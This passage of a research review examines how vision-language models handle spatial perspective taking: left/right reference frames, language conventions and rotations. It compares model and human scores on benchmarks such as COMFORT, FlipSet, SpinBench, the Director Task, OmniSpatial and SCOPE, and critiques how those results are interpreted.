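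Zhang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's opposite consistency was not significantly better than that of random answers, even from the camera's viewpoint. A model can therefore answer most yes-or-no questions correctly while its probabilities for "left" and "right" are inconsistent with each other.

### The same scenes in 109 languages

Zhang and colleagues then asked whether models follow the conventions of other languages. They translated the questions into 132 languages with Google's translation service, and dropped 23 where the translation failed a check or the model would not answer yes or no. They tested only GPT-4o, placed the ball directly in front of, behind, to the left of or to the right of the reference object, and named no viewpoint.

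In nearly every language, the answers fitted the camera's frame best, with the axes reflected as in English. A few languages, including Konkani, Kurdish and Amharic, showed no clear preference. The cosine errors for English, Tamil and Hausa follow the same pattern, although their speakers have different conventions.

| Language | Reflection | Rotation | Translation | Convention speakers prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
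| English | 35.8 | 57.3 | 53.7 | Reflection |
| Tamil | 40.4 | 55.2 | 51.1 | Rotation |
| Hausa | 41.0 | 56.1 | 53.0 | Translation |

Hausa speakers can use the English convention for front and behind, but they generally favour it less. Zhang and colleagues conclude that English may be overriding the conventions of other languages, and note that developers often train multilingual models on machine-translated captions. They also cite a similar effect in people. In a study by Bohnemeyer and colleagues, speakers of Indigenous languages who were more proficient in Spanish used the Spanish convention more in their own language.

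The result is less certain for Tamil and Hausa than for English. Their distinctive conventions assign a front to objects that have none, but these scenes used horses, cars and sofas, which already have fronts. The machine translations may also have sounded unnatural to native speakers.

*Evaluation of Multilingual Ability to Use Spatial Deictic Expressions in Vision-Language Models* (Watanabe, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) later tested models on words such as "this" and "that" in four languages. The models' choices also differed from people's, particularly in how distance to the object affected them.

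### Is the camera's view simply correct English?

A critic could reply that defaulting to the camera's view is correct, since English speakers who name no viewpoint usually mean their own. Zhang and colleagues themselves describe the default as agreeing with English usage. (They suspect that models learn it from image captions on the internet.)

Descriptions of photographs support the critic. VSR is a dataset of photographs paired with true and false statements about spatial relations. *Readout Blindness* (2026) analyses a subset of its horizontal relations, in which 507 true statements are labelled with the viewer's frame and only 67 with the object's.

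But the convention has exceptions. *Technical Report of RoboSpatial Challenge at CVPR 2026* (2026) argues that people often use "to the right of the chair" to mean the chair's own right, because that is the right of someone sitting in it. Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that people who give instructions to a robot prefer the robot's viewpoint. A model that always assumes the speaker's view would misunderstand some requests. Chen and colleagues object that tests that name the frame don't detect this problem, and report that GPT-4o specified no frame in 99% of its answers to ambiguous questions.

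The convention applies only when the question leaves the viewpoint open. "From the woman's viewpoint, is the basketball to the left of the car?" has one sensible reading. GPT-4o scored 46.7% on such questions about "left" and 45.1% on those about "right".

Questions from the reference object's viewpoint are a little more ambiguous. "The left side of the laptop" normally means the user's left, but if the laptop's front is the direction its screen faces, its left is on the other side. A model could therefore lose marks on the laptop for following ordinary usage, which would not happen with the horse or the dog.

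More explicit instructions don't necessarily help either. The RoboSpatial team told RoboBrain2.5, a VLM for robots, how an object's directions correspond to the camera's and asked it to convert between them before answering, but the model did not convert them reliably.

### Why a score near 50% is hard to interpret

COMFORT's results show that models tend to answer from the camera's viewpoint when the question names none. This tendency could also explain their failure to use a named viewpoint, since a model told to take the car's viewpoint could ignore the instruction and answer from the camera's. Xiao and colleagues cite COMFORT among the benchmarks that show a strong bias toward the camera, but the scores near 50% don't show that the bias persists once the question names another viewpoint.

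The reference objects and the woman are all side-on to the camera, so their axes are at right angles to the camera's. A model that answered every object-view question perfectly from the camera's viewpoint would therefore be right for 18 of the 36 ball positions, or exactly 50%. Guessing would give about the same score, so the score alone can't distinguish the two. InternLM-XComposer2 came close to the camera-view pattern when the question named no viewpoint, agreeing with the camera's frame 92.6% of the time and with the object's 50.5%.

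A model that matched the camera's curve exactly would have a cosine error of 50 against the object's curve. GPT-4o's error against the object's frame fell from 50.9 to 44.6 when the question named the object's viewpoint, so the instruction changed its probabilities, but not enough to produce correct answers. Scoring the same answers against the camera's frame as well would show how much GPT-4o still defaulted to that frame.

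The side-on scenes help test the depth explanation. A side-on object's front and rear point across the picture, so a model can judge them without depth, but it needs depth to judge the object's left and right. If depth were the whole problem, GPT-4o should have done well on the object's front and behind. It scored 52.1% on front and 59.7% on behind, compared with 52.5% on left and 49.2% on right.

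COMFORT uses the same picture for every wording, which keeps the objects and layout constant, but the questions still require different steps. A model that gives a wrong answer from an object's point of view could be confusing the object's front with its rear, or it could be failing to change frames. COMFORT has no questions about which way the object faces, so its results can't separate these two mistakes.

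The pictures are simple, with a high camera and little overlap between objects, so clutter and hidden objects can't explain much of the failure. But computer-drawn scenes differ from the photographs that VLMs mostly encounter, so the exact scores may not carry over to photographs.

### Newer models and other angles

Two later studies built new scenes with COMFORT's method to test techniques for improving VLMs. The scores here are for the models without those techniques.

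*Perspective-Aware Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Mental Imagery Simulation* introduced the COMFORT++ benchmark in 2025. On its questions about left and right from the viewpoint of something in the scene, GPT-4o scored 41.0%, Qwen2.5-VL 43.3% and Gemini-2.0-Flash 43.7%, all below the 50% expected from guessing. The best general model, LLaVA-OneVision, scored 55.3%.

The same study dealt with the side-on problem by drawing 60 scenes from 20 camera angles each. The models it plotted were almost perfect on left and right when the camera and the reference object faced the same way, but their accuracy fell rapidly as the two directions diverged. Guessing would have given the same score at every angle, so this is much better evidence that the camera's view influences the answers. It doesn't show why, since a model that tried to adopt the named viewpoint but couldn't tell which way the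 object faces might also answer from the camera's view.

*Keep it SymPL* (Jang, Shin and colleagues, 2026) introduced another set, COMFORT#, with four kinds of question about the scene from a reference object's position. Among these, "closer" questions ask which of two things is nearer to the reference object, "visibility" questions ask whether something is in front of it or behind it, and "facing" questions ask which thing it faces.

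| Model | Left/right | Closer | Visibility | Facing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49.8% | 84.3% | 54.2% | 49.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 38.3% | 77.8% | 52.3% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 48.2% | 72.3% | 51.2% | 51.3% |
| Random answers | 48.8% | 48.7% | 47.3% | 52.3% |

All three models did well on the "closer" task, the only one that doesn't depend on which way the reference object faces. This task requires some idea of where things are in space, although comparing distances in the flat image may sometimes be enough.

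Jang and colleagues also made scenes with balls of misleading sizes. In these scenes, GPT-5 scored 99.8% on front and behind from the camera's viewpoint but 43.6% on left and right from an object's. Trouble judging depth order therefore probably doesn't explain GPT-5's low score, at least in these simple scenes. The same can't be said of Gemini-2.5-Flash, which scored only 55.5% on front and behind from the camera's viewpoint.

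GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash date from 2025. *SATURN* (2026) provides some evidence on newer models, though it uses a different set of tasks. Qwen3.5-35B scored 62% on questions about a single camera's view and 33% on questions about an object's view. Gemini-3.1-Pro had almost the same overall score as Qwen3.5-35B, but scored 8 points lower on one group of object-view questions and 12 points higher on questions involving several cameras. All the VLMs in that comparison did best with a single camera's view.

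Models can struggle to change reference frames even without a picture. *Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026) describes grids in text and asks language models how two positions are related from the viewpoint of an agent at a third. Most models did worse on this version of the task, even though the agent always faced the same way. The larger models could tell which coordinate differed between the two positions but chose the wrong spatial word. Because the text supplied the coordinates, poor depth perception or trouble recognising an object's front can't explain those mistakes.

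## Tests of perspective taking borrowed from psychology

COMFORT shows that models fail when a question names an object's viewpoint, but it doesn't test the steps separately. Psychologists have faced the same problem with children. In Piaget's three-mountains task, a child describes how a scene of three mountains looks from other positions. A child who fails might not realise that the view would be different, or might realise it but be unable to work out the new view. Later tests distinguish these possibilities, and several research groups have adapted them for VLMs.

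*Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (2024), an early comparison, suggested that understanding people's intentions and taking their viewpoint are separate skills in models too. Every model tested scored above chance on questions about intentions, but none did on questions that required perspective taking. GPT-4o came close to human accuracy on intentions but did worse than most of the other models at perspective taking.

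### Reading a card from the other side

*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* introduces FlipSet, in which each picture shows a card with a few printed characters and a plush monkey on the far side of it. The model has to choose which of four strings the monkey sees. If the card reads "81", the correct answer is "18", the string rotated 180 degrees. The other options are "81" (the camera's view), "78" (which resembles the correct answer) and "87" (an unrelated string), so a wrong choice shows what kind of mistake the model made. FlipSet has 28 strings, each with the options in 12 different orders. Depth hardly matters because the characters are all on one flat card.

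The 103 models tested on FlipSet, including Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5, are now old. They averaged 9.0% accuracy, well below the 25% expected from guessing, and the best reached 33.9%. They chose the camera's view in 75.9% of all answers, and these choices made up 83% of their errors. Guessing can't produce that pattern, so FlipSet gives clearer evidence that models default to the camera's view than COMFORT, where scores were near 50%.

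For 24 of the models, the study added two control questions about the same pictures. The first, which the study calls theory of mind, tests whether the model recognises that the monkey sees something different from the camera. The other requires the rotated string but doesn't mention a viewer. The models averaged 90.4% on theory of mind, 26.1% on rotation and 10.3% on the full task. The study concludes that models have both abilities but can't combine them.

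The averages don't support that conclusion, because the average rotation score of 26.1% is barely above chance. A model that can't rotate a string can't be expected to work out how it looks from a monkey's point of view. The few models that could rotate some of the strings provide better evidence. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 100% on theory of mind and 50.5% on rotation, but only 33.9% on the full task. The study multiplies the two component scores to predict a full-task score of 50.5%, and treats the shortfall as a failure to combine the two skills.

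Guessing could explain the shortfall just as well. If Qwen2.5-VL-72B can rotate 34% of the strings and guesses among the four options on the rest, it would score 50.5% on the rotation question (34% plus a quarter of the remaining 66%). If it also chose the camera's view whenever it couldn't work out the monkey's, it would score 34% on the full task, very close to its actual score. The same calculation predicts 35% for InternVL2.5-38B, which scored 31.0%. These results fit poor rotation ability and a default to the camera's view, without any separate difficulty in combining skills. Scores on the full task also correlated with rotation scores (0.75) but had no relation to theory-of-mind scores.

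FlipSet also has a flaw in its geometry. The card stands upright with the monkey behind it, so the monkey would see the blank back of an opaque card or a mirror image through a transparent one. The official answers instead rotate the text by 180 degrees, which is how it would look to someone across a table if the card lay flat. For the letter "q", rotation gives "b" but a mirror gives "p". DeepSeek-VL-7B answered "p" with the explanation that the monkey was looking from the opposite side, and this was scored as an error. The flaw probably explains few of the mistakes, since models chose the lookalike option in only 8.3% of answers.

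### From turning one object to changing the viewpoint

FlipSet tests a single rotation. Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues (2026), in *SpinBench*, build up to a full change of viewpoint through seven groups of tasks, with 2,739 questions in all. The model has to:

- recognise the same car, face or household object from different angles
- say how two objects are arranged in a single picture
- say which way an object moved between two pictures
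- say which way an object turned between two pictures
- pick out the view of an object from the left, right or back
- choose the picture that shows an object after a given rotation, such as 135 degrees clockwise
- work out how a table with several objects on it looks from another side.

GPT-5 scored highest of the 43 models at 78.5%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 75.2%. People scored 91.2%. The larger models were nearly perfect at recognising objects from different angles and did well at judging how objects were arranged in a single picture. Most models were near chance on mental rotation and changes of viewpoint, so their trouble with these tasks doesn't come from failing to recognise the objects.

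The clearest test of the camera-view default uses two photographs of a person who has turned to one side. The model has to say which way the person turned, either from the viewer's perspective or from the person's own, and the two perspectives give opposite answers.

| | Viewer's perspective | Person's own perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 17% |
| Molmo-7B | 97% | 17% |
| InternVL3-38B | 66% | 27% |
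| GPT-5 | 81% | 78% |
| People | 62% | 81% |

A model that couldn't tell which way the person had turned would score about 50% on both. Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell, but mostly gave the viewer's answer even when the question asked for the person's own. GPT-5 had almost no bias. Humans tended to favor the person's point of view, so the models weren't just copying how humans answer such questions.

SpinBench also tests whether models fail because they misread the picture. Some questions show two objects on a table and ask how they would be arranged from the back or from one side. In half of the conditions, the text states how the objects are arranged in the original view, so the model doesn't have to work it out from the picture. This description matters most for the side views, where the answer depends on which object is closer to the camera in the original view.

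Without the text, GPT-5 got 97% of the back-view questions right but only about 69% of the side-view questions. Adding the text raised its side-view score to about 76%, while people scored about 94% with or without it. Poor depth perception can therefore explain only a small part of GPT-5's difficulty with side views. Four small models got fewer than 10% of the back-view questions right even with the text, probably because they repeated the arrangement it described.

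Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues also placed a depth map, a picture that shows estimated distances, next to each image. Accuracy fell for nearly every model. The models may have been unable to interpret the map, so this result is weak evidence about whether they lacked depth information.

### Half turns and quarter turns

GPT-5 did much better on the back view than on the side views, and other tests show a similar pattern. Moving to the opposite side of a scene swaps left with right and front with behind. A model can therefore get the answer by swapping the words, without working out where anything is, but that rule fails at other angles.

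Prunty and colleagues tested this with the Rotating Figure Task, which shows a top-down view of a person in a room with a number or letter on the floor. They varied the angle between the person's perspective and the viewer's from 0 to 180 degrees. Models had to say whether the number or letter was on the person's left or right, or what it looked like to the person (a 6 can look like a 9). The table gives accuracy by angle.

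| Model and question | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, left or right | 78% | 59% | 44% | 19% |
| o3, left or right | 61% | 56% | 50% | 66% |
| o4-mini, which character | 45% | 28% | 32% | 57% |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell steadily as the angle grew, as it would if the model mostly answered from the viewer's perspective. The newer models o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, did better near 180 degrees than at intermediate angles. Prunty and colleagues suggest that these models swap left and right, or turn the character upside down, without performing a true rotation.

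The task also helps to rule out trouble telling which way the person faces. In early trials the models often couldn't tell, so Prunty and colleagues drew an arrow along the person's line of sight. With the arrow, most models could usually name the wall in front of the person, except when the person faced a corner. GPT-4o also judged whether the character was in front of or behind the person with 70% to 79% accuracy at every angle. If it had confused the person's front with their back, it would have got those answers wrong too. Its 19% accuracy on left and right must therefore have another cause, most obviously that it answered from the viewer's perspective.

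GPT-4o did even worse when it had to combine the two skills to identify which character the person could see on a given side. Its accuracy was 75% when the perspectives were similar and 2% when they were nearly opposite.

### Recognising a place from a new position

These tests mostly use words such as "left" or questions about what someone in the picture sees, so a model could fail because it misinterprets whose view the question means. *4MT-VLM* (Frey, 2026) avoids this problem by adapting the Four Mountains Test, which clinicians use to assess the hippocampus, a brain region involved in spatial memory. The model gets an image of a landscape with four peaks and has to find the same place among four options. Matching colours doesn't help, because the lighting and weather have changed, and the camera may have moved round the landscape.

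Frey gave 16 models 100 questions each, 20 for each angle of camera movement. Guessing would score 25%.

| | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 35% | 35% | 10% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65% | 45% | 50% | 15% | 45% |
| All 16 models | 61% | 32% | 21% | 15% | 23% |
| One human participant | 100% | 90% | 80% | 85% | 75% |

GPT-5.6 Luna recognised every landscape when the camera stayed still, but only 31% of them when it moved. The models' combined score at 135 degrees was below chance, so their errors had a systematic cause. Frey suggests that they compared the options with a mirror image of the original picture, a method that would partly work at 180 degrees.

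Larger models recognised the landscape better but were no better at handling the new viewpoint. Accuracy rose from 30% for the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model to 75% for the largest when the camera stayed in the same place, but fell from 29% to 20% when it moved.

The two strongest models kept some information about the layout. Frey measured how much each wrong option differed from the right one by rotating one layout to fit the other as closely as possible and averaging the remaining distances between peaks. In the main test, the closest wrong option typically differed by 6.8 m. When Frey substituted wrong options so that the closest typically differed by 31.4 m, accuracy on the questions where the camera moved rose from 39% to 85% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 31% to 55% for GPT-5.6 Luna. None of the openly available models that Frey retested improved significantly.

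Nothing in these landscapes has its own front, left or right, so misreading the reference frame or an object's facing direction can't explain the failures. Poor depth perception could explain them, because predicting how the peaks look from another side requires knowing how far away they are. Trouble with rotating the layout could also explain them, and the test can't separate these two causes.

### What the director can see

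The Director Task tests whether someone uses what they know about another person's view. In the version for people, a participant and a director sit on opposite sides of a grid of slots, some of which are closed on the director's side. The director asks for "the small candle" when the smallest candle is in a closed slot, where only the participant can see it. The participant should pick the smallest candle that both can see, but even adults sometimes reach for the hidden one.

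Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, replaced the grid with coloured blocks on a table and a partition that hides one block from the director. They tested nine models on 12 scenes. The models were right 71.3% of the time when asked which blocks the director could see, but only 12.0% of the time when asked which block to move after the director said something like "move the largest block". On that second question, they chose the hidden block in 77.8% of cases. Correct moves rose to 59.3% when the prompt included both questions, starting with what the director could see.

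The models behind these averages differed widely. Gemini 3.0 Pro got every scene right in both conditions, while seven of the others got none right without the extra question. With that question, Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 0 to 12 correct scenes and GPT-5.5 from 0 to 10, but GPT-5.4 stayed at 0. Seven of the nine models also did versions in which the director could see every block. All seven chose the correct block in at least 11 of 12 scenes, so they could identify the largest or smallest block.

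In *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out that asking what the director sees might change how a model understands the request that follows. They therefore dispute the kind of conclusion that says the models knew what the director could see but didn't use that knowledge until prompted. Three of these researchers also worked on the earlier study.

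To test this, they made 160 scenes with numbered blocks, in which the partition always hides the largest block from the director. Each prompt ended by asking which block the model would move when the director said "move the largest block". The prompts came in pairs that differed only in whether they first asked which blocks the director could see. This time the extra question made many models do worse. The table shows how often five of the ten models chose the hidden block.

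| Model | Without the extra question | With the extra question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% | 13.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9% | 41.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 3.0% | 2.4% |

Across six GPT models, the increase ranged from 12 to 88 percentage points, even though the models mostly reported correctly what the director could see. Asking them to count the blocks instead had little effect.

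Guo and colleagues think the models interpreted the second question as being about their own view because the prompt already included a question about the director's view. Survey respondents do something similar. If an interviewer introduces two questions together, one about a person's relationship and one about their life as a whole, respondents tend to leave the relationship out of the second answer.

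Changes to the wording support this explanation. When the second question was about which block the director meant, the extra question raised choices of the hidden block by at most 3.6 points in the three GPT models that Guo and colleagues compared directly. Asking "Which number does the director want you to move?" also reduced errors in all six GPT models, by 12 to 76 points. Qwen3.8-27B's written reasoning is also consistent with this explanation, because in 318 of the 334 cases where the model chose the hidden block after the extra question, its reasoning treated the block as one the director couldn't see.

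Guo and colleagues then added a sentence saying that the director doesn't know about the hidden blocks and refers only to visible ones. After that, models correctly reported the director's view but chose the hidden block in fewer than 1% of answers. Some models still made mistakes, often because of a different ambiguity. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the visible block with the largest number printed on it in 44% of its answers.

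It isn't clear why the extra question helped in one study and hurt in the other, since the scenes, labels and wording all differed. But a model that gives a correct report and then makes a wrong move may still be able to use another person's perspective. An experimenter also needs to know what the model would have done without the first question. This objection applies less to SpinBench's questions about people turning, which specify whose perspective to use.

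Prunty and colleagues made a version of the task that involves both hidden objects and left and right. The director asks for something like the rightmost item "from my point of view", and the model has to ignore items the director can't see. When a hidden item also fitted the description, o3's accuracy fell from 97% to 37%. Using left and right instead of top and bottom lowered its accuracy only from 85% to 77%, but the same change lowered o4-mini's from 76% to 11%. Tracking what someone can see and working out their left and right are therefore at least partly separate problems for these models. Describing the grid in text produced similar patterns, so poor vision isn't the main cause of these errors.

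### Comparing models with people

Human scores are more informative for some of these tests than for others. SpinBench has human results, FlipSet has none, and Frey's come from one person, who scored 82% on moved viewpoints. That score shows that the task is possible, but not how well people usually do it. SpinBench's human average of 91.2% isn't an upper limit, since GPT-5 scored 100% when judging which of two objects was nearer, while people scored 81%.

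Zhang, Sun and colleagues compare their models with people in earlier Director Task experiments. On average, the models did 59 points worse at choosing a block than at reporting what the director could see. The gap was about 44 points for adults, 59 for teenagers aged 14 to 17 and 72 for children aged 7 to 9. A similar gap doesn't mean that models and people behave alike. Kimi K2.6 had a gap of 42 points, close to the adults', because it did badly on both questions.

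Questions that are hard for people are only partly the ones that are hard for models. In SpinBench, models tended to score lower on the kinds of question that took people longer, but the correlation of −0.54 accounts for less than a third of the variation. People also find left and right harder to judge as the angle grows, whereas o3 and o4-mini did better near 180 degrees than at intermediate angles. If people mentally rotate themselves while models swap the words "left" and "right", the same test measures different skills in each.

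The tests also leave out much of what makes ordinary photographs difficult. FlipSet's printed characters may lead models to read out the text as it appears in the image, a problem that doesn't arise when the question is about a parked car. The partition in the Director Task requires only level-1 perspective taking. GPT-6 Astra chose the hidden block in just 2 of 800 answers, but it never had to work out which side was the director's left.

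## Benchmarks of photographs and rooms: how large the gap is now

Ordinary photographs contain clutter, partly hidden objects and people in unusual poses, which are mostly absent from the tests borrowed from psychology. In September 2026, Xiao and colleagues compared several VLMs on three benchmarks made largely from photographs. On one of them, OmniSpatial, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra had the highest object-view score. It answered 81% of camera-view questions correctly, but 56% of object-view questions and 53% of questions about imagined viewpoints. People scored at least 90% on all three kinds of question.

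### How the benchmarks are built

By 2025, the strongest models scored above 90% on some older benchmarks of basic relations such as left, right, near and far. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) therefore aimed to write harder questions for *OmniSpatial*. They found many of their pictures on the web, and annotators wrote two- or four-option multiple-choice questions about them by hand.

In the perspective-taking part, one camera-view question is "How many dancers have their left foot in front?" One object-view question is "Which direction are they facing, from their own perspective?", with the options "their left", "their right", "forward" and "backward". One imagined-viewpoint question is about the direction of a white electric car from the viewpoint of someone riding a tricycle. Random guessing scored 22.6% on the camera-view questions and 25.8% on the imagined-viewpoint questions.

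*3DSRBench* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has 2,100 questions about photographs from MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and 672 about computer-drawn rooms. Xiao and colleagues used two of its four categories. Orientation questions are about which side of an object faces the camera, or whether something is in front of, behind, to the left of or to the right of an object from its own point of view. For example, the expected answer to "Is the bottled water on the left or right side of the man?" is the man's own right. Multi-object questions are about relations such as which of two things a chair is facing.

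Ma and colleagues also mirror each photograph, which swaps the answers "left" and "right". A model therefore gains nothing from having learned that drivers often sit on the left side of a car.

The third benchmark, *ViewSpatial-Bench* (2025), has two tasks from the camera's perspective and three from the perspective of a person in the scene. *GeoAnchor* (2026), which uses it to test a training method, reports that the benchmark has over 5,700 multiple-choice questions, 4,607 of which need only one image. The pictures come from MS-COCO and from ScanNet, a collection of indoor scenes. Xiao and colleagues used two of the person-perspective tasks, which ask where an object is from the person's viewpoint and which way the person is facing. They left out the camera-perspective tasks, so their results don't measure the gap between the two perspectives on this benchmark.

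### Scores in September 2026

The table shows the results that Xiao and colleagues collected for general models as a comparison for their own method. "Medium" and "high" are settings for how much the model reasons before answering. The human scores come from the papers that introduced the benchmarks.

| Model | OmniSpatial, camera view | OmniSpatial, object view | OmniSpatial, imagined | 3DSRBench, orientation | 3DSRBench, multi-object | ViewSpatial, direction of object | ViewSpatial, way person faces |
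|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra (medium) | 81.4% | 55.9% | 53.0% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 77.2% | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna (medium) | 83.3% | 49.7% | 45.8% | 60.0% | 55.3% | 70.1% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (high) | 84.3% | 48.1% | 45.8% | 43.2% | 46.8% | 60.1% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (medium) | 80.4% | 42.6% | 49.4% | 34.9% | 44.8% | 51.4% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.2% | 47.1% | 44.6% | 48.2% | 48.7% | 65.5% | 56.2% |
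| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 74.3% | 34.5% | 39.5% | 38.3% | 44.1% | 43.9% | 60.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 67.8% | 34.2% | 40.2% | 27.7% | 38.3% | 42.4% | 57.6% |
| People | 98.5% | 94.3% | 90.3% | 97.7% | 94.9% | – | – |

On OmniSpatial, every model scored 25 to 40 percentage points lower on object-view questions than on camera-view questions. For people the difference was 4 points. More reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 5 with both kinds of question, so the gap hardly changed.

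The gap has narrowed since 2024. In tests by Zhang, Jia and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 76.0% on camera-view questions and 39.5% on object-view questions, while OpenAI's o3, from 2025, scored 77.1% and 48.4%. If those scores are comparable with the newer ones, the gap for OpenAI's best model in each comparison fell from 36 points to 29 and then to 26, mostly because object-view scores rose. The comparison by Xiao and colleagues includes no GPT-6 model, so it may understate what the newest models can do.

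Some of the smaller differences in the table mean little. Judging from the percentages, OmniSpatial has 102 camera-view questions, 376 object-view questions and only 83 about imagined viewpoints. With 83 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 3.6 points lower on imagined viewpoints when it reasoned more, a difference of three questions. The gap between camera-view and object-view questions is too large to be due to chance. For GPT-5.6-Terra, the margin of error on that gap is about 9 points.

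### What counts as guessing

The 3DSRBench scores are harder to interpret because the chance level depends on the scoring method. Ma and colleagues ask each question as many times as it has options (two or four), reordering the options each time, and count it as correct only if the model is right every time. Someone who guesses afresh each time has a 1/4 chance (½ × ½) of passing a two-option question and a 1/256 chance of passing a four-option one. About two-thirds of the orientation questions have two options, so the chance level is 16.8%. Someone who guesses once and keeps the same answer in every order scores 41.7%.

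Xiao and colleagues don't say whether they repeated the questions, so Claude Sonnet 5's 43.2% on orientation could be far above chance or barely above it. If they asked each question only once, Claude Sonnet 5 did about as well as guessing, and InternVL3.5-8B, at 27.7%, did much worse than guessing. GPT-5.6-Terra's 63.3% is above chance either way.

The original results, which use the strict marking, allow a fairer comparison between question types. Location questions in 3DSRBench are about which of two objects is closer to the camera, whether two objects are near each other, or whether one is directly above another.

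| Model | Location | Orientation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.6% | 21.6% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 68.9% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Random answers, fresh guess each time | 25.0% | 16.8% |
| People | 96.4% | 97.7% |

People scored slightly higher on orientation questions than on location questions, but the models scored much lower on orientation. Location questions usually require some sense of depth, so poor depth perception alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But the models are old, and the lower chance level for orientation questions explains some of the difference.

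Ma and colleagues also describe an error made by a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that writes out its reasoning. The model had to identify which side of a man some bottled water was on from his perspective. Its reasoning correctly stated that the man was facing the viewer and included a plan for taking his viewpoint, but it then placed the water on his left instead of his right. This error is consistent with a failure to combine information, because the model had already identified the direction the man was facing. A single example can't show how common such failures are.

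### Finding the object but not the facing direction

On *ViewSpatial-Bench*, GPT-5.6-Terra scored 77.2% on questions about where objects are from a person's viewpoint, but only 45.1% on questions about which way the person is facing. This is surprising because a model normally has to know which way someone is facing to tell whether a lamp is on their right, so the second task should be easier.

Two of the smaller models show the opposite pattern. InternVL3.5-8B scored 42.4% on the direction of objects and 57.6% on which way the person faces. GLM-4.6V-Flash did best of the general models on the facing task, though it was among the weakest on nearly everything else. Across these seven models, scores on the facing task mostly fall as scores on the object-direction task rise, whereas they should rise together if the object-direction task depended on the skill that the facing task measures.

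One possible reason is that the facing task requires more precision. An error of 40 degrees in the facing direction often doesn't change which side an object is on, but it could lead to a wrong answer if the options for the facing task include both "forward" and "forward-right".

The wording may matter more. From their own perspective, people always face forward, unless the question is really about how the head is turned relative to the body. An OmniSpatial example has the same problem. It asks which way people are facing "from their own perspective", and the official answer is "their right". A model could correctly identify how someone is standing and still be marked wrong for giving the direction relative to the camera. A weaker model that tends to answer "forward" could score well if most people in the photographs are looking straight ahead.

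The two tasks may also use different photographs. An experimenter would have to ask a model both questions about the same person to find out whether it can locate objects from that person's viewpoint without knowing which way the person faces. GPT-5.6-Terra's 45.1% is therefore weak evidence that it reads facing directions badly.

### One scene from eight sides

*Diagnosing Spatial Consistency across Perspectives and Viewpoints in Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of question more carefully. Its benchmark, SCOPE, has 20,144 questions about 939 scenes, 664 of them computer-drawn. Each scene appears from eight positions spaced 45 degrees apart on a circle around its centre.

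A camera-view question might ask where a bench is relative to a red trash can from the camera's perspective, while an object-view question might ask where a box is from a dog's perspective. Each question has four options, and Kim and colleagues balanced the correct answers across eight directions. The table shows the results for single pictures.

| Model | Camera view | Object view |
|---|---|---|
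| GPT-5-mini | 89.6% | 34.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 88.9% | 22.4% |
| RoboBrain-32B | 87.4% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.2 without the picture | 23.8% | 27.2% |
| People | 97.7% | 83.1% |

The gap between camera-view and object-view scores is over 50 points for the three best models, compared with 15 for people. Larger models did better only on camera-view questions. The smallest Qwen2.5-VL model scored 46.4% on these and the largest 68.2%, but their object-view scores were 25.8% and 25.5%.

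Object-view scores near 25% could come from guessing or from always answering from the camera's view. As the camera circles the scene, the correct answer from the dog's viewpoint stays the same, while the answer from the camera's view passes through all eight directions. Suppose the correct answer is "right". The camera's answer is also "right" in one of the eight pictures. In two others it is "front-right" or "behind-right", neither of which is an option, so the model has to choose between "right" and a neighbouring direction and would be correct about half the time. It would be wrong in the other five, which gives about two correct answers out of eight, or 25%. COMFORT has the same problem. Reporting accuracy separately for each angle between the camera and the dog would distinguish guessing from a default to the camera's view.

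Kim and colleagues also check whether a model contradicts itself. In their opening example, they ask models "When sitting on the bench, where is the road located?" about eight pictures. The road and the bench don't move, so the answer should be the same each time, but the models' answers changed from picture to picture. Some of those answers must therefore be wrong, whichever one is correct.

The correct answer to a camera-view question changes predictably as the camera moves, so Kim and colleagues convert each answer to the first picture's viewpoint and count a scene as consistent only if all eight answers agree. GPT-5-mini was consistent in about 51% of scenes and Gemini-2.5-Pro in about 50%, although both got nearly 90% of the individual questions right. Thirteen people who answered a subset of the questions were consistent in 87.5% of scenes. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models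 may rely on shortcuts that work only from some viewpoints.

Ordinary errors can explain those figures. If a model gets 89.6% of the pictures right and its errors are independent, it will get all eight right in about 42% of scenes (0.896⁸). GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Pro and RoboBrain-32B were all consistent more often than that. The consistency score shows how often a robot moving around a room would get at least one contradictory answer, but it isn't separate evidence of shortcuts.

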